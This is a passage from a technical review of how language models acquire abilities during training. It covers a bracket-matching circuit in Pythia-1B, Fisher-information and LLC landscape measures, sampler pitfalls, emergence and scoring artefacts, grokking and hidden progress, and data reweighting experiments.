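Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, chose a task with a known solution, closing nested brackets. In a string such as ( [ ] {, the correct closing bracket is the partner of the most recent unmatched opening bracket. A program can find it with a stack, a list that gains an entry at each opening bracket and loses its last entry at each closing one. The correct contents of the stack are known at every position, so researchers can test whether a model represents and uses them.

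The model was Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers of eight heads and one MLP, or 144 components. Ji and colleagues removed each component in turn, then restored components one by one to find a set that recovered 80 per cent of the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. After studying attention patterns, probes and patching results, they assigned 26 components to five stages:

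1. The MLP and all eight heads of the first layer encode the current bracket.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next five layers update the stack.
3. Five heads in later layers read which type of bracket needs closing.
4. One MLP converts this type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

The researchers tested their account on new strings. The components in the second stage write information about the stack along 24 directions of the residual stream. Removing these directions from the components' output cut accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. When the researchers kept only the directions specified in their account, the model retained 76 per cent of its preference for the correct bracket, so the circuit explains most but not all of the behaviour.

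On the main test strings, which had four types of bracket, Pythia-1B gave the correct closing bracket the highest probability only 59.5 per cent of the time. This is partly because the scoring counted opening brackets as errors, even though one was legal at 89 per cent of the scored positions. Opening brackets made up 77 per cent of the errors. When the researchers compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first 86 per cent of the time. A more important limitation is that the skill improved gradually, so the study does not test whether the landscape changes when an ability appears abruptly.

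### Fisher information

To measure the landscape around one component, Ji and colleagues changed its parameters by a small amount u and calculated K(u), the average KL divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the changed model. Near the checkpoint,

K(u) ≈ ½ uᵀFu,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, is the Hessian of K at the checkpoint. Half the sum of its eigenvalues μ (the curvatures) is the quantity that the study calls the Fisher trace, which is larger when random changes to the parameters disturb the predictions more. The researchers measured each change relative to the typical size of the parameters in the same weight matrix.

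The Fisher trace reflects how much a component matters in a way that the LLC does not. Suppose the divergence is ½s²(θ − 1)², where θ is the component's only parameter and equals 1 at the checkpoint. The Fisher information is s², and removing the component by setting θ to 0 causes a divergence of s²/2. If s grows from 1 to 10 during training, both increase a hundredfold, while the LLC stays at 1/2.

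A change to a component's parameters can also be treated as a change to its activations, because the component affects the rest of the network only through its output. Recording how the output changes at every position and adding that change to the original model's activations gives the same predictions as changing the parameters. In a direct check, the predictions matched exactly for an MLP and to within about 0.00002 in log-probability for an attention head. Landscape measurements and ablations therefore both change a component's output and measure the effect on predictions. As with susceptibilities, they can still disagree, because an ablation is a much larger change.

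The Fisher matrix also determines most of what an LLC estimate can show near the checkpoint. If K is exactly quadratic, the estimator gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ).

This sums the earlier one-direction formula over all directions, with τ in place of nβ. Here r is the typical size of the sampled changes when only the pull towards the checkpoint limits them, so r² = 1/γ.

When τr² is small, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace. When τr² is large, each direction with a curvature well above 1/(τr²) contributes about 1/2, so the estimate is roughly half the number of constrained directions. For example, if one component has a single direction of curvature 100 and another has a hundred directions of curvature 1, both estimates are about 0.005 at τr² = 0.0001. At τr² = 100, they are 0.5 and 49.5.

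In Pythia-1B, the number of directions that count as constrained depends on where one sets the cutoff, because the curvatures ranged without a gap from large to extremely small. Each tenfold increase in τr² multiplied the count by about four over much of the range, and by more beyond that.

### The sampling problem

Ji and colleagues accepted a parameter change only if the model still made nearly the same predictions. The average KL divergence could be at most 0.02 nats, the loss could change by at most 0.1 nats, and accuracy could change by at most two percentage points. These limits applied both at the closing brackets and across all positions. No weight matrix could move by more than half its typical parameter size.

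The researchers drew 128 random directions for each component and moved its parameters both ways along each one, giving 256 samples. When the changes were 2.5 per cent of the parameters' typical size, all 256 samples met the limits for 99.96 per cent of the component–checkpoint pairs across 33 components. At 20 per cent, all 256 did so for only 52 per cent of the pairs.

For the smaller changes, the Fisher matrix typically predicted the average divergence to within 0.04 per cent. At larger values of τr², the quartic terms typically added only about 0.03 per cent to the LLC estimate. Nearly all of the estimate near these checkpoints therefore comes from curvature, which weakens the practical case for using an LLC estimate instead of measuring curvature. This does not contradict SLT, which defines the LLC only in the limit as the rise in loss approaches zero.

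The usual sampler, SGLD, did not stay near the checkpoint. Its random noise accumulates, so after S steps with a step size of η, each parameter has typically moved by about √(ηS). For one attention head, 160 steps at η = 0.000025 move each parameter by about 0.063, which is large compared with the weights of a billion-parameter model. In tests with these settings, the median movement was 4.8 times the typical size of the parameters. When the researchers sampled the whole model at the final checkpoint, its loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, close to the 10.8 nats expected from assigning every token in the vocabulary equal probability.

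Those settings pulled the parameters back only weakly, so the researchers repeated the tests with the settings of a standard software library.

| SGLD settings | Typical movement, relative to parameter size | Runs that ended within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own weak pull (γ between 0.012 and 0.1) | 4.8 | 0 of 48 |
| Standard pull (γ = 100), smaller steps | 3.0 | 0 of 48 |
| Standard pull (γ = 100), larger steps | 6.9 | 0 of 48 |
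| Very strong pull (γ = 1,000,000) | 0.08 | 48 of 48 |

With the standard pull toward the checkpoint, most LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. The sampler had followed the gradient to a lower loss, in effect training the model further on the bracket strings. A pull strong enough to keep the samples within the limits made the gradient's effect negligible. The samples were then random changes around the checkpoint, so the estimate would be little more than a multiple of the Fisher trace.

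The criticism is serious, but these tests do not show that all LLC estimates at this scale are wrong. They covered five components and the full model at four checkpoints, on bracket strings, with a plain version of SGLD. Urdshals et al. and Gordon et al. used a version that adapts the step size to each parameter. To find out whether the criticism applies to that version, researchers would need to measure how far its samples move and how much the loss rises.

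Large disturbances can also provide information that small ones do not. SGLD estimates from samples far from the checkpoint correlated with how well a probe could read the distance to the most recent unmatched bracket from the activations (partial rank correlation 0.46). No measurement near the checkpoint showed such a relation. However, the correlation fell to 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so it may reflect two slow trends more than changes that happened at the same time.

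### When the landscape changes, and where

At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates from a more careful sampler ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.16 on ordinary text containing brackets, though that test had only 177 scored positions. The two correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when the researchers perturbed all parameters by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to each parameter's size.

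To study timing, Ji and colleagues compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints. They measured a component's causal effect as the KL divergence caused by setting its output to zero. They then calculated partial rank correlations, which use the order of the values and control for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation between changes in a component's Fisher trace and changes in its causal effect was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 per cent of components. The median correlation between the values themselves was only 0.15.

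Most of this agreement was not specific to individual components. When the researchers paired each component's Fisher trace with the median causal effect across the model, the correlation was 0.50, nearly the same as with the component's own effect. When they used the effect of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. The Fisher trace therefore indicates when causal effects are changing across the model, but gives little information about which components' effects are changing.

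The comparison includes two other measures. The gain Fisher is the curvature when a component's whole output is scaled slightly up or down. The count of constrained directions is the LLC estimate for a quadratic loss at τr² = 1,000,000. For both measures, the correlations also control for the Fisher trace.

| Measure | Correlation with the component's own causal effect | With the model's median causal effect | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, 118 other components |
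|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The gain Fisher is clearly specific to the component, but its high correlation with ablation effects is not surprising. Ablation scales the component's output to zero, so the agreement mainly shows that small and complete reductions have similar effects. After the researchers accounted for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining relation to causal effects (0.07).

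The count of constrained directions is closer to what the LLC is supposed to measure. It was specific to the component too, but it hardly tracked the growing effects of the circuit's own components, where it would have been most useful. Ji and colleagues explain that these components came to matter more by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained. This is the case where s grows from 1 to 10 and the LLC does not change.

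A component's landscape can change because parameters elsewhere in the network change. The researchers built hybrid models from neighbouring checkpoints on a coarser schedule, taking a component's parameters from one and the layers before or after it from the other. From these hybrids, they attributed about 44 per cent of the changes in Fisher trace to later parts of the network, 35 per cent to earlier layers and 21 per cent to the component itself. Late in training, the Fisher traces rose because the components' inputs had changed. Changes in the components' own parameters alone would have lowered the traces slightly.

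Another problem is that when heads can substitute for one another, measuring each head's landscape separately can miss their joint effect, as can removing each head separately. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads together reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, measured as a difference in logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities). The reductions from removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate causal effects (0.71), but not with changes in their joint effect (0.03).

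Ji and colleagues had some success with pairs of components. For each pair, they measured how much one component's influence on the predictions depended on the other's, and compared this with how much the effect of removing both differed from the effect expected from removing each separately. The two measures correlated at 0.14 to 0.16 for circuit pairs on three new batches of strings, and at about 0.05 for control pairs. The correlation is repeatable but too weak to identify a circuit.

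### Following the circuit itself

Interventions at successive checkpoints can show how components exchange roles. Ji and colleagues followed three heads in the eighth layer on strings with two types of bracket. At step 1,000, removing head L7H4 harmed the predictions, while removing L7H5 or L7H2 made little difference. By step 3,000, the model relied on L7H5 and L7H2 instead, and removing L7H4 improved the model's score. At the end of training, only L7H2 still made a clear positive contribution.

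The circuit also became more compact. On the same task, the number of components needed to recover 80 per cent of the model's preference for the correct bracket fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 16 at step 16,000 and 13 at the end. This complicates the comparison with the landscape because the researchers used the same 26 components at every checkpoint. Some of those components may have had other roles earlier in training, which could have contributed to the weak correlation for the count of constrained directions.

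Probes help show what the model represents, but their results can be misleading. A probe predicted nesting depth from the untrained model's activations with an R² of 0.86, so being able to decode depth later in training is no evidence that the model has learned to calculate it. The distance to the most recent unmatched bracket is a better sign of learning, because the probe's R² for it rose from 0.03 at the start of training to 0.56 by step 2,000 and 0.68 at the end.

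The drawback of interventions is that researchers must choose a task and a way to disturb the model, and the method of disturbance can change the result a great deal. On one set of strings, setting the outputs of all eight first-layer heads to zero reduced the final model's preference for the correct bracket by 1.78, while replacing each output with its average at that position reduced it by only 0.14. Yin and Steinhardt's study of induction and function-vector heads also depended on knowing in advance which two kinds of head to look for.

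Researchers can take landscape measurements for every component and checkpoint without first proposing a circuit, and susceptibility clusters can suggest patterns that nobody has thought to test. The evidence from bracket matching suggests that a change in the Fisher trace is a reason to look for a new mechanism somewhere in the model, but finding it still requires interventions. The gain Fisher may be more useful for narrowing the search, because it is specific to a component and does not require a replacement value. It would probably still miss groups of heads that can substitute for one another.

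## Tests at checkpoints: suddenness, order and early signs

The most direct way to find out when a model acquires an ability is to give every checkpoint the same test. The shape of the resulting score curve depends on both what the model has learned and the researchers' choices: how they score the answers, how many training runs they compare and what score they count as success. These choices affect whether abilities seem to arrive suddenly or in a fixed order, and whether a measurable change inside the model seems to come first.

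### Jumps that come from the scoring

The objection that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised in 2023 applies to nonlinear metrics as well as all-or-nothing scores. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make abilities seem to emerge, while linear or continuous ones show smooth, predictable change.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the loss on each token is ℓ, then p = e^(−ℓ), and the chance that the whole answer is right is e^(−10ℓ). Token edit distance is a metric that gives partial credit. It counts the tokens one would have to change to correct the answer, and here it averages about 10(1 − p).

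| Loss per token (nats) | Chance of getting each token right | Average edit distance | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 6.3 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 3.9 | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 2.2 | 8% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 0.0625 | 94% | 0.6 | 54% |

The loss halves at every step and the edit distance falls steadily, but the exact-match score stays close to zero before it climbs. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.7 per cent scores zero on a 100-question test about half the time.

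This arithmetic shows how scoring can produce a jump, but not how often it does. Wei and colleagues had already considered the problem in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They found that the jumps remained on three text-generation tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, when they used metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU. However, BLEU rewards matching runs of words, so it isn't linear in the number of correct tokens either.

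A metric such as token edit distance can be smooth because it measures something other than the ability in question. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. On a word-unscrambling task in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), edit distance improved with scale and then levelled off, but it hardly separated easy questions from hard ones and did not correlate well with exact match.

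### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, related test scores to average loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 datasets. Plotted against loss, the scores of all three models fell on the same curves, so a small model did about as well as a large one at the same loss. Xia and colleagues had found much the same in the OPT models.

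On eight datasets, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, and then improved gradually. These four are MMLU and C-Eval, which contain exam questions in English and Chinese, and GSM8K and its Chinese translation, which contain school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher average loss lack it and models with lower average loss have it.

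To answer Schaeffer and colleagues, they scored the exam questions with two continuous metrics. Like accuracy, the probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, began to improve earlier. But a model can lower its Brier score without knowing any answers. With four options, a model that picks one at random and gives it a probability of 1 has an expected score of 1.5. If it gives each option 0.25, the score drops to 0.75, although the correct option's average probability is 0.25 in both cases.

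This is good evidence that discontinuous scoring does not explain every threshold, but the check with continuous metrics covered only the exam questions. On the mathematics problems, a model has to get several steps right to score at all, so the scoring could still explain the threshold. The evidence for improvement below 2.2 nats comes from only three training runs. Du and colleagues trained another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens each. Their results support the claim that loss predicts performance, but all 28 models stayed close to chance on the four threshold tasks.

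The scores bend upwards at the threshold without jumping. The threshold value of 2.2 nats applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer. The cause of the threshold is unclear. Models may have to learn the multiple-choice format before they can show what they know, but scores on a reading-comprehension test with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the four threshold tasks behave differently because they are harder.

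### Identical training, different outcomes

A jump can also depend on which training run researchers test. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds, which determine the initial parameters and the order of the data. After the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

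As the models got larger, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy both rose fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at the size where successful runs became the larger group. Someone who trained only one model of each size would probably conclude that the ability required a model of about that size. But some runs succeeded with smaller models, down to a minimum of three layers or, in a series that varied the width, two heads per layer.

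The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. A single bad token determines this measure, so it is closer to exact match than average loss would be. Their experiment with language models is better evidence that the split does not depend on using exact match. They took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, 80 versions of the 500-million-parameter model split into a group with almost no correct answers and a group at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The distribution of loss on the answers also had two distinct peaks.

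The lower group scored worse than guessing because these models failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. The split therefore mostly reflects whether a model relearned the format, not how much it knew. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on the same mixture, scored around chance or better.

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, but runs also differ in when they acquire an ability during training, as they did in Baherwani and colleagues' repetition task. Averaging over such runs hides the jumps, just as averaging over tokens does. If every run goes from 5 to 95 per cent within a few hundred steps, but at different points over 50,000 steps, their average rises slowly throughout. A smooth curve averaged over many seeds is therefore not evidence that any single model learned gradually.

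### How stable the order is

Abilities could appear in the same order even if their timing varies. Liu and colleagues tested this on published checkpoints of the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 models, using 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks made by chaining simple ones. One composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING", which requires producing the "-ing" form and capitalising it. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that skills appear in a similar order in different models and that composite skills appear no earlier than their components. The hypothesis goes further than the quantization model, which treats skills as independent.

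The main comparison covers ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and about 20 checkpoints for each. Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 80 per cent. Models first learned to copy and to work out whom a pronoun refers to in simple sentences. They then learned to change case and word form, then to translate, and they learned the hardest reasoning tasks last. The rank correlation between two models' task orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Agreement was high even between model families trained on different data.

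The agreement depends on using a fixed threshold. When the researchers dated each task to the point where a model reached 50 or 80 per cent of its own best score, the mean correlation fell to about 0.5, and the lowest was below 0.1. They point out that a relative threshold can assign a date to a skill that a model never really acquires. For example, a model whose best score is 4 per cent reaches the 50 per cent threshold when it scores 2 per cent.

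That objection to relative thresholds is fair, but fixed thresholds can exaggerate how closely models agree on the order of learning. Tasks that a model never learns all tie for last place, so two models can agree partly because they fail the same tasks. A fixed threshold also does not separate when learning starts from how fast it proceeds. If two tasks begin to improve at the same time, the one that improves more slowly counts as learned later.

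The evidence mostly supports the hypothesis that composite tasks appear no earlier than their components. This held in 54 of 76 cases, while the composite appeared before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. If the three tasks appeared in random order, without ties, the composite would come last a third of the time and first equally often. Ties count in favour of the hypothesis, and widely spaced checkpoints make them more likely, but the tendency is still clear. All three cases in which the composite came first involve finding a first letter. Liu and colleagues' example of the simple first-letter task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, so the simple task may have been harder than the step it was supposed to represent.

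Exact-match scoring may also contribute to the delay. A capitalised or reversed word often takes more tokens to write than the original, so the model has more chances to make a mistake.

### Predicting the curve of an untested task

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a model's internal representations could predict how its accuracy on a composite task had developed. For each task, they averaged the model's activations at the point where it begins its answer, which gives a function vector like those in the studies of few-shot learning. They then predicted the accuracy a_c(t) on a held-out task at checkpoint t as

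a_c(t) ≈ Σ_j w_j a_j(t),

where a_j(t) is the accuracy on another task at the same checkpoint. The weights w_j depend on how similar the tasks' function vectors are, and they stay the same throughout training. The predicted curve is therefore a fixed mixture of the curves of other tasks, based mainly on tasks that the model represents in a similar way.

Across 26 held-out tasks, the mean R² ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. One 7-billion-parameter model had an R² of 0.99 for translating French into English and capitalising the result, but only 0.51 for the same task from English into French.

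R² here is the squared correlation, which doesn't measure errors in the level of a curve. A prediction that was 30 percentage points too low at every checkpoint would still have an R² of 1. When the mixture contained only simple tasks, R² for the 13-billion-parameter model was 0.86, slightly higher than with all the tasks, but the average error rose from 10 to 24 percentage points. Most accuracy curves also rise during training, so many of them will correlate with each other whatever the function vectors contain.

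The method also cannot forecast an ability that has yet to appear. It uses the other tasks' accuracy at the same checkpoint, and it builds function vectors only from prompts that the model answers correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task at least sometimes. The result still supports a link between how a model represents tasks and when it learns them.

Experiments on small models suggest that the order in which models acquire tasks is stable when the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and less so when they are similar. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight algorithmic tasks at three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model. Billa counted a task as acquired when accuracy stayed at 50 per cent or more for three checkpoints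 in a row.

Every model learned to copy and reverse digits within 800 steps, while two-digit addition took at least 2,600. But the models sometimes learned the hardest tasks in a different order. The smallest model learned three-digit addition at step 7,500 and the hardest version of modular arithmetic at step 16,000, while the largest learned the addition at step 13,000 and the modular arithmetic at step 5,800. Random variation may explain part of this reversal, since another run of the smallest model took 19,500 steps to learn three-digit addition.

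### Grokking and hidden progress

A network can also change internally for a long time with little effect on its test scores. In grokking, a network soon fits its training examples almost perfectly but fails on new ones, and much later its accuracy on new examples rises abruptly. Researchers often study this with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2.

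Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a one-layer transformer solved this task after grokking. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the network's circuit uses Fourier features. Such features represent each number as an angle on a circle, so the network can add numbers by adding angles, using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

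An angle returns to its starting point after a full turn, so representing numbers as angles handles the wrap-around in modular addition. Once Nanda and colleagues understood the finished circuit, they could measure how far it had developed at earlier checkpoints. These progress measures improved before accuracy on new examples did. They require someone to understand the finished circuit first, so they are of little use for an ability that no model has yet acquired.

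Hidden progress does not depend on memorising the training examples, as grokking does. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks and used each example at most once. On six of these tasks, the lowest loss they could reach improved slowly or hardly at all as they increased compute, and then dropped quickly. Similar drops occurred within single training runs. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain these drops, because the researchers measured the loss itself.

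The researchers then looked for intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would calculate, such as the carry bits in binary addition. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's activations, and compared the results with probes of an untrained network. While the loss was still on its plateau, the probes could detect several of these quantities, which Naidu and colleagues call quiet features. The features did not always appear in the order the algorithm uses them, and some that depend on each other appeared together.

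To test whether the models used the features, the researchers removed each one by changing the activations just enough that its probe could no longer detect it. In 16-bit addition, removing the carry bits raised the loss from less than a billionth of a nat to 0.03 nats, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. In breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connected points, removing the list of points still to visit raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13 nats. But removing another quiet feature, a bit of the first number, had no effect in 16-bit addition or multiplication.

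These ablations were run on models that had already learned the tasks, as the tiny losses before ablation show. They are good evidence that the finished models use most of the features tested, but they don't prove that the features the probes found on the plateau later became part of the solution. Many quiet features became harder to read after the loss dropped, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models may have switched to other representations.

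### Representations that collapse and recover

Searching for carry bits requires a guess about how the model solves the task. Billa looked for early signs that require only examples of it. The main measure, RankMe, estimates how many dimensions a model's activations occupy. It takes the singular values of the activations in the last layer, divides each by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and calculates

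RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Ten equal shares give a value of 10, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4.

In every model, RankMe fell sharply for all eight tasks within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 at every model size, which would fit a representation of numbers on a circle, since a circle needs two dimensions. At the middle level of difficulty, all six models acquired the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) only after RankMe had reached its lowest point. They often learned easier tasks while RankMe was still falling.

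The collapse is a weak early sign. Billa called tasks hard if models typically took thousands of steps to learn them, so almost anything that happened in the first 1,000 steps would come before them, including the end of the planned increase in learning rate at step 1,000. The collapse also occurred for multiplication in the smallest model, which never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, so it doesn't distinguish abilities that will appear from those that won't. Billa acknowledges that RankMe does not predict the order in which models learn the hard tasks.

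Billa's probes could read correct output tokens from the activations before the models could do the tasks. Just before the smallest model learned to copy five digits, it got none of the answers right, while a probe got 81 per cent of the tokens right. Part of this gap comes from scoring, because the model had to get all five tokens right, while the probe was scored on each token. If the probe's errors were independent, it would get all five right only 35 per cent of the time.

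The log-probability of the correct answer was an earlier sign than RankMe in many cases, and it is easier to measure. It reached the halfway point between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50 per cent. When log-probability was at its halfway point, accuracy was typically still between 0 and 15 per cent. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' point that accuracy can hide gradual improvement. In the models with 7 to 85 million parameters, log-probability on the hard tasks usually passed its halfway point before RankMe reached its low point. When Billa used the quarter-way point instead, RankMe never reached its low point before log-probability passed that mark at any of the five model sizes tested.

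Billa prefers to date abilities by accuracy because a model at the halfway mark still cannot do the task. This is a good reason not to credit the model with the ability, but log-probability is no less useful as a warning. A better reason for caution is that early gains in log-probability may have little to do with the task. Billa's models chose among 41 characters, so guessing gives a loss of 3.7 nats per character. A model that learns only that answers contain nothing but digits lowers this to 2.3 nats, 38 per cent of the way to zero, without learning any arithmetic.

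The pattern also appeared in three Pythia models, but the evidence that it precedes an ability in them comes from a single task. Billa tried seven additional benchmarks and found one, a logical deduction task, that the 2.8-billion-parameter model learned late. Its accuracy was 0 per cent until step 10,000, 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at the end. RankMe had reached its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before the ability became clear. The 410-million-parameter model failed to learn the task, although its RankMe collapsed in much the same way. Its accuracy peaked at 28 per cent and then fell to 4 per cent.

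### The LLC before and during a transition

Billa also estimated the LLC and found no distinct change before the models acquired abilities. This is weak evidence that the LLC gives no early sign of them, because Billa measured it only in the smallest model, with 405,000 parameters, and describes the result inconsistently. In one description, the LLC peaks around step 400 and then declines continuously. In another, which concerns modular arithmetic, it rises at the same time as accuracy. The sampler's pull towards the checkpoint was also 100 times stronger than in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, which may have made the estimates depend more on curvature.

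In grokking, the LLC changes more clearly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tracked it as two-layer networks learned modular addition. These networks were not transformers, and each hidden unit squared its input. The main experiment used addition modulo 53, 1,024 hidden units and 100 random seeds. After the networks fitted their training examples, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples climbed, even though the estimates used only training data. The paper's interpretation is that the networks moved from a more complex solution that memorises to a simpler one that generalises.

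The LLC peaked before accuracy on new examples rose sharply, so the peak could in principle serve as a warning. But the trace of the Hessian, a simple measure of curvature, peaked at about the same time. The two measures separated only after the networks had learned the task, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise. Someone watching during training would also have to see the LLC fall for a while before knowing it had peaked.

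The study's formulas don't explain why the LLC falls. For the main experiment, they give at most about 27,000 for a memorising solution and about 81,000 for a typical generalising one, which would imply a rise instead. The two values are not directly comparable, because the first is calculated with the input weights fixed and includes only the output weights. A generalising solution that relied on few distinct hidden units could have a much lower LLC, but the final estimates grew in proportion to the number of units. The evidence that grokking leads to a simpler solution therefore comes from the measured curve rather than the formulas.

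Differences in training may also explain the different results. The grokking networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, so they could memorise the examples first and switch to another solution later. Billa generated new examples throughout training, which left little to memorise. A peak followed by a fall could be typical of networks that replace a memorised solution. If so, we should not expect it before every new ability in a language model that sees most of its text only once.

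## Intervention: changing the data to change what is learned and when

Most of the evidence so far comes from training runs that researchers observed without changing. If an explanation of why an ability appears is correct, changing the proposed cause should make the ability appear earlier, later or not at all. In an early test of this kind, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture by adding smeared keys. Researchers can also change the training itself by varying how often the model sees each example, how much each token counts towards the loss, or what the model trains on first.

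Many of these experiments measure only how fast the average loss falls. A faster fall saves computing time, but it does not show which abilities the model learned sooner. To show control over a particular ability, researchers have to specify it beforehand, predict which change to the data will affect it, and measure it directly.

### Training on what the model is about to learn

Wang and colleagues used their fitted learning times to decide what a model should train on next. They trained a reference model with 290 million parameters and estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens. A model has to process everything before a token to predict it, so selecting single tokens was impractical. They ranked whole samples of text instead, by the share of their tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and split the ranking into ten groups. From step 2,000, they continued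 training on a mixture with more of the top groups and less of the bottom ones. As a control, they continued training on the original mixture.

On the same validation text, the loss fell 11 per cent faster with the reshaped mixture than with the original. Training loss also fell faster, but with enough further training it would have levelled off higher than on the original mixture, so the reshaped mixture was not simply easier text. Because the two training losses level off at different values, the mixtures should be compared on the shared validation text.

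The fitted learning times helped in a new run, which suggests they were not only noise. But the top samples might be better training text at any stage, in which case their learning times would be irrelevant. Wang and colleagues tested this on their synthetic arithmetic problems. They resumed a 400,000-step run at three points and trained for another 10,000 steps from each. Each time, they moved 10 percentage points of the sampling probability from problems that the reference run had learned very early to one of 100 groups with later learning times.

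| Step at which training resumed | Learning times of the most useful problems (approximate steps) | Speed-up in reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000–125,000 | 2.3 times |
| 200,000 | 200,000–240,000 | 3.4 times |
| 300,000 | 280,000–360,000 | 5.6 times |

Extra weight on problems far from the current stage made little difference and sometimes slowed learning. A problem that was useful at step 300,000 did almost nothing at step 100,000, so its usefulness depended on the stage of training. As the learning-time account predicts, the extra weight also moved learning times earlier without making the typical drop in loss steeper.

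In another test, the researchers replaced the correct answers to 5 per cent of the training problems with wrong ones. When the reference run had never learned those problems, validation loss hardly changed, so the model seems to have gained nothing from their correct answers, at least over 10,000 steps. When the reference run had learned them early, the model forgot some of what it had learned, and its loss rose before falling again at the usual rate.

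These speed-ups are much larger than the 11 per cent on real text. One likely reason is that each arithmetic problem has a single answer to learn, while a sample of ordinary text mixes tokens that are learned at many different times. Upweighting the whole sample therefore also upweights tokens that the model has already learned or cannot yet learn.

A fixed weighting also goes out of date as the model improves. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a second policy, which fits a power law to each sample's loss, predicts how much further the loss will fall, and keeps shifting sampling probability towards the samples with the largest predicted fall. They trained a 290-million-parameter model from scratch on 5 billion tokens and switched the policy on after 1,000 steps. From then on, the model reached a given validation loss about 1.12 times as fast as the control, which saves about 11 per cent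 of the remaining steps. If fitting the curves took as much compute as a full training run, it would take nine or ten later runs on the same data to save that much compute.

### Counting only some tokens in the loss

Lin and colleagues had already found a way to select individual tokens. They gave the model complete texts but left many tokens out of the loss, as Şahin and colleagues later did to discourage copying. To choose the tokens, they first trained a reference model on 500 million tokens of curated mathematics, some of it generated by GPT models. They then calculated, for each token,

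excess loss = current model's loss − reference model's loss.

If the model's loss on a token is 3 nats and the reference model's is 1, the excess loss is 2, and the model probably has something to learn. If the losses are 5 and 4.9, the token is hard for both models and may be unpredictable. If they are 0.2 and 0.1, the model has already learned it. Lin and colleagues trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on only the 60 per cent of tokens with the highest excess loss, and one with 7 billion on the top 70 per cent.

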